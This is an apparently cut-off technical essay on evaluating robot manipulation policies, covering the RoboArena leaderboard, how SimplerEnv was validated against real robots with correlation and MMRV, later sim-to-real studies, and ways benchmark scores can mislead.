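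Relative ratings and completion rates can give very different impressions of how capable a policy is. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, led the index, with odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π₀. But on the real robots of one benchmark, RoboDojo-RC, the top language model fully completed only about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use.

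RoboArena's progress scores contain some absolute information, since anyone with the data could calculate the share of rollouts that scored 100. Comparing that share over time would be risky, because evaluators can choose harder tasks as the policies improve, so a decline might not mean that the policies got worse. Also asking evaluators whether the robot attempted the requested task would take a few seconds and give a rate of off-task behaviour for each policy.

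### The leaderboard in 2026

RoboArena has grown into a public leaderboard that companies compete to top. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, reported the leading scores in early June 2026:

| Policy | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit v1.6 | Spirit AI, a start-up in Hangzhou | 1,924 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Nvidia | 1,881 |
| DreamZero | Nvidia | 1,763 |

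If these are ordinary Elo ratings, the 43-point lead at the top means that Spirit v1.6 would beat Nvidia's policy in about 56% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. Confirming an advantage this small using only direct comparisons between the two would take around 500 comparisons.

Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote for the maintainers that they had seen some evidence of manipulation over the previous weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams had volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks policies whose ratings rest on few trials. Spirit's policy had this mark when the post appeared, which means only that its rating was uncertain.

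Unfinished evaluations can distort a ranking if the missing ones aren't random. Suppose a policy wins half of its comparisons, but an evaluator abandons half of the ones the policy is losing. Its recorded win rate rises to 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%, a gain of about 120 Elo points. To do this, the evaluator would have to know which policy was which, and the blind protocol is meant to prevent that. But teams host their own policies, so a team could in principle see from its server when its policy was running. This weakness in the design is not evidence of what happened in June. The original paper had already noted that nobody had tested the system against dishonest evaluators.

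Readers can check some of this against the public recordings RoboArena released in August 2025 and February 2026. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) also lists a July 2026 release with 3,883 sessions and 10,783 rollouts. If the original 612 sessions had seven rollouts each and the rest had two, the total would be 10,826. That is close to the listed number, so the release probably contains the original study and about 3,300 newer comparisons.

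Other leaderboards don't show clearly which policy is best. The blog post reports no consistent order among the top models. Nvidia's simulated RoboLab had no entry for Spirit, because Nvidia's staff choose and run the policies. Nvidia reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's.

### Successors

Two newer projects address different limits of RoboArena. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) still relies on human preferences but runs the robots in simulated copies of real scenes. People only compare the results and no longer have to set up, reset or supervise the trials. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as a texture or an object's position, which is difficult in RoboArena because evaluators choose their own scenes. However, the ranking now depends on the simulator as well as the judges.

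RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face, also uses physical robots but adds more kinds. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, describes plans for more than 100 robots in 140 environments, from cheap desktop arms to humanoids, and 10,000 hours of evaluation. RoboArena's original study used a single type of arm, so it couldn't show whether a policy's rank carries over to another robot. The partners also intend to publish every rollout, including the failures. If the instructions are included, outsiders could label the videos and work out how often each policy attempted the requested task.

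## How SimplerEnv was built and validated against real robots

RoboArena still needs people to run every comparison on a physical robot. A simulation doesn't, but it helps people choose a policy only if the policies that do best in it also do best on real robots. In May 2024, Li and colleagues built SimplerEnv to meet this condition and compared its results with real trials. The policies they tested are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark.

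Robotics researchers often train a policy in simulation and then test it on a real robot, but SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation after they have been trained on real robot data. Li and colleagues wanted to preserve relative performance, so that a policy that beats another on a real robot also beats it in simulation. They did not try to reproduce each policy's real success rate. This makes a simulation much easier to build, because an exact copy of a kitchen would require artists to model every surface and someone to measure each object's friction and centre of mass.

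Researchers in robot navigation had already judged simulators this way. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a scan of it. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, real and simulated success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. One reason was that the models had learned to slide along simulated walls after hitting them, whereas a real robot stops. Changing the settings raised the correlation to 0.844, but the researchers chose the new settings to maximise it, so that figure is probably slightly too high. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a similar effect for policies trained on real demonstrations. Scores from an existing set of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, compared with 0.895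 for simulations that matched the real experiments.

### Matching the arm's movements

The same command can move a simulated arm differently from a real one, and a small difference can make a grasp fail. Li and colleagues gave the simulated Google Robot the real controller's settings and replayed the commands from a successful demonstration, but the gripper missed the coke can.

They therefore tuned two settings for the arm's joints. Stiffness determines how strongly a joint pulls towards its commanded position, and damping determines how strongly it resists motion. The tuning used a small sample of existing recordings, so nobody had to collect new data. A program replayed the recorded commands in simulation and compared the gripper's path with the real one. With d_t for the distance between the two gripper positions at step t and θ_t for the angle between their orientations, the error over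 T steps is

L = (1/T) × Σₜ (d_t + θ_t / 2).

The program searched in three rounds for the stiffness and damping that gave the lowest error, narrowing the range each time. This tuning only makes the simulated arm respond to commands as the real one did, and it doesn't involve any policy.

Li and colleagues modeled the objects less precisely. They gave most objects a uniform density, found through Google or GPT-4, and friction values typical of the material. The cabinet took the most work because someone had to model its moving drawers by hand.

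### Matching the pictures

A policy trained on real photographs may fail in simulation just because the pictures look artificial. Li and colleagues' main remedy, which they call visual matching, starts by placing the simulated objects over a real photograph:

1. Take the first frame of a real test video and erase the robot and the movable objects with an image-editing tool.
2. Render the simulated scene and mark every pixel that shows the robot or something it can move, including the cabinet.
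3. Keep the marked pixels and fill in the rest from the photograph.

The policy receives the picture M × simulation + (1 − M) × photograph, where M is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the others.

When a marked object in the simulation looked very different from the real one, the researchers cut the real object out of a photograph, lined up the simulated object with it, and projected the photograph's colours onto the simulated surface. They copied the robot's colours from real videos. The Google Robot's arm changes colour as it moves through the light, so they made four versions of the arm and averaged the results.

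A single photograph can serve as the background only if the camera stays still. The method also leaves out details such as the shadows objects cast on the real table.

Li and colleagues also tried an alternative called variant aggregation, which averages a policy's success over several simulated scenes instead of imitating a particular room. They made a basic scene and two variations each of its background, lighting, distractor objects and table surface. This borrows from domain randomization, in which developers train a robot in many varied simulations so that it can cope with the real world. The hope is that no single unrealistic detail will affect the average much.

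### Pearson correlation and MMRV

To check whether the simulation preserves relative performance, researchers need the real and simulated scores of several policies. Let R_i be policy i's real success rate and S_i its simulated one, and let R̄ and S̄ be the averages over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σᵢ (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[Σᵢ (R_i − R̄)² × Σᵢ (S_i − S̄)²].

It is 1 if the points (R_i, S_i) lie exactly on a rising straight line, around 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

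Li and colleagues introduced a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes all the policies that the simulation places on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real gap among them. It then averages these gaps over the N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |R_i − R_j| × v_ij,

where v_ij is 1 if the simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Here is an example with three policies.

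| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | In the wrong order with | Largest real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | B | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | A | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | None | 0 |

The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13, and the Pearson correlation is 0.58.

MMRV also limits how much real performance a developer can lose by trusting the simulation. Viola (2026) proves in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that if one of N policies has the highest simulated score, with no tie, its real score is at most N/2 × MMRV below the highest real score. In the example, the limit is 3/2 × 0.133 = 0.2, which is exactly what the developer loses by choosing B instead of A.

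Either measure can be misleading alone. The Pearson correlation falls if the points lie on a curve, even when the simulation ranks every policy correctly. When the policies are about equally good, a few lucky trials can also change it drastically. MMRV avoids both problems but ignores the size of the simulated scores. Simulated scores of 3%, 2% and 1% for A, B and C would give a perfect MMRV of 0, although they would make all three policies look useless. MMRV is also low whenever the policies' real scores are similar. If those scores are 52%, 51% and 50%, MMRV is under 0.02 even when the simulation reverses the order.

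Adding very weak policies to the comparison improves both measures. Suppose the example also includes D, which scores 0.1 in reality and 0.05 in simulation, and E, which scores 0 in both. The correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.89 and the MMRV falls from 0.13 to 0.08, but B still scores higher than A in simulation.

### The 2024 comparison

Li and colleagues tested six policy checkpoints, or saved versions, on the Google Robot tasks. Three came from a single training run of RT-1. According to the download names in SimplerEnv's documentation, they date from 1,120, 58,240 and 400,120 training steps, so the earliest had less than 0.3% of the training of the last. The others were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base, all trained on a collection of data from many robots. On the WidowX, the researchers tested only RT-1-X, Octo-Base and the smaller Octo-Small.

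Besides the coke can, "move near" and drawer tasks, the Google Robot had to open the top drawer and put an apple in it as a single task. The protocol calls for 216 real trials per policy on the Google Robot and 96 on the WidowX, or 1,584 across all policies. Operators called off most of one policy's drawer trials, and Li and colleagues report about 1,500 real rollouts in total and about as many simulated ones.

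For comparison, they also ranked the policies by validation error, which measures how far a policy's predicted movements are from those in recorded demonstrations. It requires neither a robot nor a simulator. These are the results for the Google Robot:

| Method | Average correlation | Average MMRV | Drawer correlation | Drawer MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual matching | 0.924 | 0.056 | 0.942 | 0.027 |
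| Varied scenes | 0.778 | 0.143 | 0.486 | 0.235 |
| Validation error | 0.308 | 0.375 | 0.231 | 0.306 |

Visual matching predicted performance on real robots much better than validation error did. The comparison is slightly unfair because no separate validation data was public for the Google Robot, so the researchers used 25 demonstrations from the training data. But validation error did no better on the WidowX, where held-out data was available. On all four WidowX tasks, policies with a lower error tended to succeed less often.

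The drawer columns average two tasks, opening or closing a drawer and the task with the apple. Varied scenes predicted real performance poorly on both. RT-2-X had the highest simulated score for opening and closing drawers (35.3%), but its real success rate was 48.1%, compared with 87.0% for the fully trained RT-1. RT-2-X also came first on the apple task in simulation, but it succeeded only 7.4% of the time in reality, where RT-1-X did best with 40.7%. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to the unrealistic pictures, which affect some policies more than others. Viola calculates that if a developer had used the varied scenes to choose a policy for each of the four tasks, the real success rates of those policies would have averaged 19.7 percentage points below those of the best policies. With visual matching, the gap would have been 1.7 points.

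### Scores for individual policies

The averages hide some ranking errors. This table gives the real success rates and the simulated ones with visual matching:

| Policy | Coke can, real | Coke can, simulated | Move near, real | Move near, simulated | Drawers, real | Drawers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 63.3% | 44.2% | 87.0% | 73.0% |
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92.0% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 35.4% | 79.6% | 56.5% |
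| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 31.7% | 63.0% | 59.7% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 73.3% | 77.9% | 48.1% | 25.0% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 35.0% | 4.2% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
| RT-1, barely trained | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.9% |

On the coke can task, the simulation reversed the order of the three policies that did best on the real robot. The correlation is still 0.976 because all three are far ahead of the two weakest. The MMRV is also low, at 0.031, because the largest real gap between the three is only 6.7 points. That low value is reasonable here, since the order measured on the real robot may also be wrong. With 75 trials per policy, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −4 to +17 points.

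The error on "move near" is more serious. Octo-Base succeeded in 35.0% of real trials and the barely trained RT-1 in 1.7%, yet Octo-Base scored slightly lower than that RT-1 in simulation. This pair accounts for the task's entire MMRV of 0.111.

The simulated scores are also poor estimates of the real success rates. Most are too low, some by more than 20 points. Li and colleagues found significant differences between real and simulated results for three of the six policies on the coke can task, three on "move near" and two on the drawer tasks. Their claim was only about relative performance, so this doesn't contradict it, but a 50% success rate in SimplerEnv doesn't mean that a real robot will succeed half the time.

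The barely trained RT-1's 0% score on the real drawers is based on only two trials, too few to be reliable. The same policy closed drawers in 27.8% of simulated attempts, so it might have closed a few real ones with more trials.

The WidowX results are weaker evidence because there were only three policies and 24 trials per task. The simulation ranked the policies correctly on every task except putting a carrot on a plate, where Octo-Small narrowly beat Octo-Base in simulation but lost to it in reality, 8.3% to 25.0%. The correlation for stacking blocks had to be 1.000 because Octo-Small had some successes in both simulation and reality, while the other two policies had none in either. Octo-Small stacked the blocks in only three of 24 real trials (12.5%).

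### Which parts of the simulation mattered

Li and colleagues then made parts of the simulation less accurate, or left them out, to see which ones the results depended on. With worse settings for the arm's joints on the coke can task, both the error in the gripper's path and the MMRV went up:

| Joint settings | Error in the gripper's path | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.131 | 0.031 |
| Altered | 0.267 | 0.070 |
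| Altered further | 0.432 | 0.100 |

The SimplerEnv paper tested the visual changes with three policies on the drawer tasks. The last column is the average difference between the real and simulated success rates.

| Photograph | Cabinet matched | Robot matched | MMRV | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.087 | 27.2 points |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 32.8 points |
| Yes | No | No | 0.087 | 19.8 points |
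| Yes | Yes | No | 0.142 | 25.3 points |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.050 | 13.6 points |

The complete method worked best, but partial versions sometimes did worse than making no changes. With the photograph and the matched cabinet but an unmatched robot, the MMRV was higher than with no changes. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between parts of the picture may make the policies perform worse. The differences in success rates are better evidence than the MMRV, which can take only a few values when there are three policies.

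The objects' physical properties mattered much less. When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight, the correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990, and the MMRV didn't change. Varying the drawers' friction also had little effect on the agreement, although both kinds of change moved individual success rates by up to 15%. This supports the decision to look up densities instead of measuring them, at least for light, rigid objects. They did not test soft objects such as cloth.

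They also rebuilt the coke can and "move near" tasks with varied scenes in Isaac Sim, a different simulator. With five policies, the correlation on the coke can task was 0.973, about the same as before. But the fully trained RT-1 succeeded in only 41.0% of rollouts, compared with 89.8% in the original simulator. The policies' relative scores changed much less between simulators than their success rates did.

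### Changing the scene and wrapping the arm

A developer might also want to know which changes to a room would trouble a policy. Li and colleagues tested two versions of RT-1, trained with and without artificially altered images, and compared the simulated effects of five changes with those in real tabletop tests. For the version trained without altered images, success changed by these amounts on average:

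| Change | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Lighting | 5.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Distractor objects | 8.0 points | 11.1 points |
| Table surface | 14.4 points | 38.9 points |
| Camera position | 47.3 points | 45.8 points |

The order is the same in both columns, though the simulation greatly underestimated the effect of the table surface. The figures also count rises and falls in success alike. In simulation, for example, new backgrounds raised this policy's success on "move near" from 46.7% to 53.3% and 56.7%. The matching order therefore shows that the simulation identified which changes mattered most, but not that it predicted whether they would raise or lower success.

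The arm-wrapping experiment is a better test because the prediction came before the real-robot trial. In simulation, Octo-Base picked up the coke can in 29.3% of attempts with one set of arm colours and never with another, while RT-1-X's success rate ranged only from 50.7% to 65.3% across arm colours. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76.0% to 52.0%.

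As the simulation predicted, Octo-Base was more sensitive than RT-1-X, losing all of its successes while RT-1-X lost about a third. In percentage points, however, the drops were similar, at 29 for Octo-Base and 24 for RT-1-X. RT-1-X's drop was also larger than the whole range of its success rates in simulation, so the experiment confirmed that Octo-Base was sensitive but did not confirm the simulated finding that RT-1-X was robust.

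### What six checkpoints can establish

The six Google Robot checkpoints range from almost untrained to fully trained, and their real success rates on the coke can task run from 13.3% to 92.0%. As with AutoEval's drawer tasks, a high correlation across such a range mainly shows that the simulation can distinguish a bad policy from a good one. Among the three best policies on the coke can task, the correlation is −0.93, compared with 0.976 across all six. But with only three policies this close together, the data can't show whether the simulation ranks similar policies correctly.

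The six policies also vary less than six unrelated models would. Three are the same model at different stages of training, and RT-1-X shares its design. Li and colleagues added a seventh policy, an RT-1 trained only to pick up coke cans. It came fifth of seven both in simulation (40.3%) and in reality (68.0%), which is mildly encouraging.

The results also depend on which policies a developer is choosing between. Viola's figure of 1.7 points for visual matching assumes that all six are available for every task. With the least favourable pair for each task, following the simulation would lose 14.2 points on average, largely because of the error with Octo-Base on "move near". Viola also considers adding a new policy to the comparison. Even if it is of the same general kind as the old ones, a 95% guarantee can be informative in every case only if researchers have validated at least 19 policies.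 This is a worst-case result, so the simulation may still rank a seventh or eighth policy correctly, but the 2024 data aren't enough to guarantee it.

Li and colleagues wanted SimplerEnv to give developers a quick signal while improving a policy. They did not present it as a replacement for real trials, and they write that a simulator "will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world." One sensible use is to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on a robot. Viola estimates that for the Google Robot tasks, running real trials only for the top three policies in simulation would have saved 41% of the real trials, with a 95% chance of choosing a policy within five points of the best one. This estimate assumes that the published success rates are exact.

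Researchers can also estimate a single policy's success rate by combining a few real trials with many simulated ones, but the simulation then has to predict which starting scenes the policy will fail in. A high correlation between real and simulated success rates across policies doesn't show that it can. In one test in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the correlation between paired real and simulated trials was about −0.05, and running more simulations didn't narrow the uncertainty about the real success rate.

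## How far simulation scores predict newer policies and instruction adherence

Li and colleagues validated SimplerEnv in 2024 with policies that are now old, and a flaw in a simulation can affect a new policy differently. A developer who wants to rely on simulated scores therefore has to compare simulated and real results again, using the policies under consideration. Even if the success rates still agree, the robot may be failing for different reasons in simulation and in reality.

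### Repeating the validation with other policies

A fair comparison tests each trained policy in simulation and in the real world with the same instructions, success rule and time limit. It should include several policies of similar quality, since very weak ones inflate the correlation. Besides the correlation and the MMRV, it helps to calculate how much real-world success a developer would lose by picking the policy with the highest simulated score.

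Zhou and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in 2025 as part of their work on AutoEval. They tested six policies in SimplerEnv, 50 times on each of four tasks, and compared the results with human evaluations on the real WidowX. SimplerEnv already had a scene for moving an eggplant from a sink to a basket. The researchers added the reverse task and built a drawer scene by following SimplerEnv's own guide. They left out cloth folding because the simulator didn't support soft objects. Their published counts give these results:

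| Task | Correlation | Best in simulation (real success) | Best on the robot | Real success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 0.94 | Open π₀ (48%) | OpenVLA (80%) | 32 points |
| Close the drawer | 0.27 | SuSIE (26%) | MiniVLA (98%) | 72 points |
| Eggplant to basket | 0.13 | Open π₀ (14%) | MiniVLA (76%) | 62 points |
| Eggplant to sink | 0.85 | Open π₀ (94%) | Open π₀ (94%) | 0 points |

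Zhou and colleagues cite opening the drawer as a task where SimplerEnv matched reality well. Yet on that task, Open π₀ had more successes than OpenVLA in simulation (34 to 32) but fewer on the real robot (24 to 40).

Their example of a bad mismatch is putting the eggplant in the sink, where Open π₀ succeeded 6 times in simulation and 47 times (94%) on the robot. A developer who tested only Open π₀ in simulation would probably have discarded it, but would have chosen it after testing all six policies, because none of the others succeeded more than three times in simulation. The MMRV for this task is 0, even though Open π₀'s simulated success rate is 82 points too low.

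The error went the other way with the basket, where Open π₀ succeeded 45 times in simulation but 7 times on the robot. These opposite errors nearly cancel when averaged over the two eggplant tasks, so its success rates look close, at 51% in simulation and 54% in reality.

A developer who relied on the simulation would have lost 41.5 points of real success per task on average, compared with 1.7 points for SimplerEnv's original Google Robot tasks. A good validation result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a new scene or new policies. The larger loss doesn't prove that the original scenes have become unreliable, since the robot, tasks and policies were all different, and Zhou and colleagues built the drawer scene themselves. They suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others.

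### Small changes to the stacking task

A simulated score may also depend on test details that have little to do with the skill it is meant to measure. In their June 2026 audit, Jiang, Tan and colleagues changed SimplerEnv's WidowX stacking task, in which the robot must put a green block on a yellow one. They tested four policies, with 288 rollouts per policy in each condition.

| Policy | Official task | Instruction reversed | Blocks on a raised support | Blocks and arm moved |
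|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 31.3% | 55.6% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 47.6% | 27.4% | 38.9% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 10.8% |

The reversed instruction asks for the yellow block on the green one. A policy that always stacked the blocks in the familiar order would fail this test, so the results for X-VLA and Dexbotic are fairly good evidence that they used the instruction to choose which block to move. CogACT-Base lost about half its successes, which may be because it often stacked the blocks in the familiar order or because it is worse at gripping the yellow block. A record of which block it moved first would help distinguish these explanations.

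X-VLA and Dexbotic did much worse when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, and X-VLA's lead over CogACT-Base shrank from 39 points to 9. Jiang, Tan and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so X-VLA and Dexbotic may have learned to act as if every block rests on the table.

Moving the blocks and the arm clearly hurt only the two weaker policies. X-VLA's 4-point drop and Dexbotic's 6-point drop could be due to chance. The published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they were calculated as if all 288 rollouts were independent, but the official task repeats 24 starting layouts 12 times each.

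The policies' training data should cover all of these changes. BridgeData V2, the standard training dataset for these tasks, contains about 53,000 demonstrations on a real WidowX. Jiang, Tan and colleagues found 41 demonstrations in it that put green on yellow and 30 that put yellow on green, and the word "tower" appears in 282. They therefore interpret the drops as overfitting to a narrow test. They didn't repeat the changes on a real robot, so nobody knows whether performance would also drop there.

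### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv's scores are useful partly because the simulator looks very different from the real recordings policies normally train on. If a policy trained only on recordings of a real WidowX can still stack simulated blocks, it has transferred its skill to a new setting. But SimplerEnv doesn't restrict the training data, so a developer can avoid the need for transfer by training the policy in the simulator.

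Jiang, Tan and colleagues showed this with a separate small policy for each of the four WidowX tasks. Each policy has 22 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as X-VLA. A script generated 120 successful demonstrations per task in the simulator, five for each of the 24 official starting layouts, with the objects shifted by 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15°.

| Task | Successes out of 24 |
|---|---|
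| Stack the blocks | 24 |
| Carrot on plate | 23 |
| Spoon on towel | 21 |
| Eggplant in basket | 23 |

The total is 91 out of 96, compared with the 92 that X-VLA's developers report. Each of the four small policies learned only one task, so it didn't need an instruction. None was trained on robot data from outside the simulator, and all four might fail completely on a real WidowX.

By contrast, the small model that scored 0% on these tasks in the same audit had learned from the real BridgeData recordings. The comparison isn't perfect, because that model had to learn all the tasks and read the instructions, but the training data probably explains most of the difference.

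The researchers adjusted their demonstration generator until it produced a high-scoring policy, so 91 out of 96 is not a fair estimate of how well this method usually works. The result shows that such a score is possible without transfer, but not that X-VLA got its score this way. X-VLA was trained on a broad mixture of real and simulated data and may well have the skills the benchmark is meant to test, but we can't tell from its score.

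This also makes the 2024 validation less applicable. In that study, simulated scores predicted real ones for policies trained on real recordings, and there is no reason to expect the same for a policy trained on near-copies of the test. Jiang, Tan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how similar it is to the test.

### Newer comparisons of simulation and reality

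Giving every policy the same small amount of training in the simulator can still make an evaluation more accurate. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested this with five VLAs: π₀, π₀-FAST, π₀.₅ and two versions of GR00T. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks on a real DROID robot and matching tasks in three simulators, SimplerEnv, VLA-Arena and the newer REALM, which has more realistic images. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object.

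REALM agreed best with real-world results overall, with an average correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SimplerEnv. The best simulator depended on the kind of change. When the instruction was reworded, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-world tests, while SimplerEnv's correlation was 0.086. When the scene looked different, VLA-Arena's ranking had no correlation with the real one.

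When the policies were fine-tuned on ten demonstrations per task in REALM, the average correlation rose to 0.878. With 20 demonstrations, the simulation was worse than without fine-tuning at showing which changes hurt the policies most. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which can make a policy less sensitive to changes such as new wording. Fine-tuning also means the policy tested in simulation is no longer exactly the one tested on the real robot.

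These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only five policies, with five real rollouts per policy, task and type of change. If the policies are treated as a random sample, a correlation of 0.8 across five policies has a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.99.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds a simulated scene from one video of a real one. The researchers compared real and simulated success on seven tasks and report an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. Five policies attempted the four easier tasks without further training. Only three policies, fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task, attempted the three harder tasks, and a correlation across three policies can easily be high by chance.

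Ranawaka and colleagues also tested PolaRiS, an earlier system that reconstructs real scenes, and report that its average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. If both averages cover the same tasks, PolaRiS's average was at most about 0.32. But they skipped the brief fine-tuning of policies on simulated data that PolaRiS normally includes. Their result is therefore evidence that PolaRiS works poorly without fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how well PolaRiS works when used as its developers intended.

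*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version of PolaRiS to compare four methods for training robots from videos of people. Across four tasks, real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.89. The researchers used each method to train separate policies for the simulation and the real robot, so the result concerns the methods rather than individual policies. The correlation also pools all 16 combinations of method and task. In simulation, every method did much better at putting a mug on a plate than at fitting a ring onto a peg. If the same was true on the real robot, the correlation would be fairly high even if simulated scores didn't predict which method was best.

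*RoboDojo* has the largest set of policies, though its success checks have errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and 10 of them on 18 real tasks. They say that the two sets of tasks don't correspond and aren't meant to measure transfer. For the ten policies, the published average scores in simulation and on real robots have a correlation of about 0.70. π₀.₅ came first in both settings, but InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots and eighth of the ten in simulation. That gap could come from a weakness of the simulation or just from the difference between the tasks.

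| Simulator | Policies or methods | Matched tasks | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, tested with newer VLAs | 5 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 5 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| SimFoundry | 3 or 5 per task | 7 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| H2RBench | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| RoboDojo | 10 | None | 0.70 | Not comparable |

This table is not a ranking of simulators, because the studies used different tasks and policies and only the first three rows come from the same experiment. H2RBench's correlation pools tasks, while SimFoundry's is an average.

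In a learned video simulator, a neural network predicts what the cameras would show after each of the robot's movements, so nobody has to model a drawer's hinges or measure friction. Google DeepMind has evaluated robot policies this way with its video model, Veo. The simulator doesn't provide object coordinates that a program could use to check for success, so a person or another model has to judge the generated video. If the network shows a firm grasp where the real object would have slipped, even a perfect judge will record a success that wouldn't have happened on the real robot.

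### Equal success rates with different failures

These correlations all compare success rates, so they don't show whether a robot that ignores an instruction in reality also ignores it in simulation.

Suppose a policy attempts "put the bowl on the plate" 100 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, with a mug also on the counter.

| Outcome | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the bowl on the plate | 60 | 60 |
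| Reaches for the bowl but fails to grasp it | 40 | 0 |
| Puts the mug on the plate | 0 | 40 |

The success rate is 60% in both settings, but the robot goes for the requested object every time in simulation and only 60% of the time in reality. A developer who saw only the simulation would try to improve the policy's grasping, which wouldn't fix any of the real failures.

Testing more policies may not reveal that they fail for different reasons in simulation and in the real world. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in both settings, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, even if every simulated failure is a missed grasp and every real failure involves the wrong object.

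The success rate limits how much the two settings can differ in how often the policy chooses the right object. If a policy succeeds in 60% of rollouts in both settings, it chose the right object in between 60% and 100% of them, so the settings could differ by up to 40 percentage points. At a 95% success rate, they could differ by at most 5. If the success checks are right, matching success rates are therefore much better evidence for strong policies than for weak ones that the policy chooses the right object equally often in both settings.

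Even a very high success rate in both simulation and the real world is weak evidence of instruction adherence if a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. In SimplerEnv's carrot task, for example, the scene contains only one carrot and one plate.

Policies with the same success rate can fail in different ways. In *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026), two-armed robots had to put a cube in a chest while holding its lid open. In simulation, π₀.₅ and the smaller policy ACT both succeeded in 26.7% of 300 rollouts. π₀.₅ most often failed at the first stage, which involved handling either the lid or the cube. ACT usually got past that stage but had trouble handling both at once. A single policy could likewise have the same success rate in two settings but fail differently in each.

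In Ranawaka and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ stood out on a fruit-serving task that depends on following language, and GR00T N1.7 stood out on putting a marker in a cup, which requires a precise grasp. Agreement between simulation and reality is more informative about adherence on the fruit task, because a robot that ignores the request should often fail. Scoring the parts of each task separately raised the average correlation between simulated and real results from 0.90 to 0.95.

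*A Practical Recipe* recommends that simulators make policies "fail like the real world", but it measures this by how much each type of change lowers success. For each policy, the changes are scored from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most damaging. On the real robot, the average scores were about 0.01 for changes in appearance, 0.24 for new wording, 0.68 for new layouts and 1 for unfamiliar objects. In REALM, changes in appearance also did the least damage and unfamiliar objects the most, with new wording at 0.47 and new layouts at 0.64.

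A developer can use this to predict which changes are likely to cause trouble, but not what the robot will do wrong. An unfamiliar object might reduce success by the same amount in both settings while causing missed grasps in simulation and wrong choices in reality. The language test mainly reworded the request, so a policy that ignored the text would do equally well before and after the change. VLA-Arena's high correlation on that test is therefore weak evidence that it would detect such a policy.

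### A paired test of failure types

A direct test would record what the robot did in both settings. It could work like this:

1. Build the same scene in simulation and reality, with at least two objects that the robot can put on the plate. Choose 40 starting layouts and match them with an image overlay.
2. From each layout, ask the same policy once for the bowl and once for the mug. This gives 80 rollouts in each setting and prevents a preference for one object from looking like obedience.
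3. Give every rollout one label from a list written beforehand: success, right object but missed or dropped, right object in the wrong place, wrong object, or no object moved. Code can do this in simulation, while people label the real videos. They should also label some simulated videos, to check that they and the code apply the labels in the same way.
4. Compare the share of each label, as well as the success rates.

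One simple measure of disagreement is

D = ½ × Σₖ |sₖ − rₖ|,

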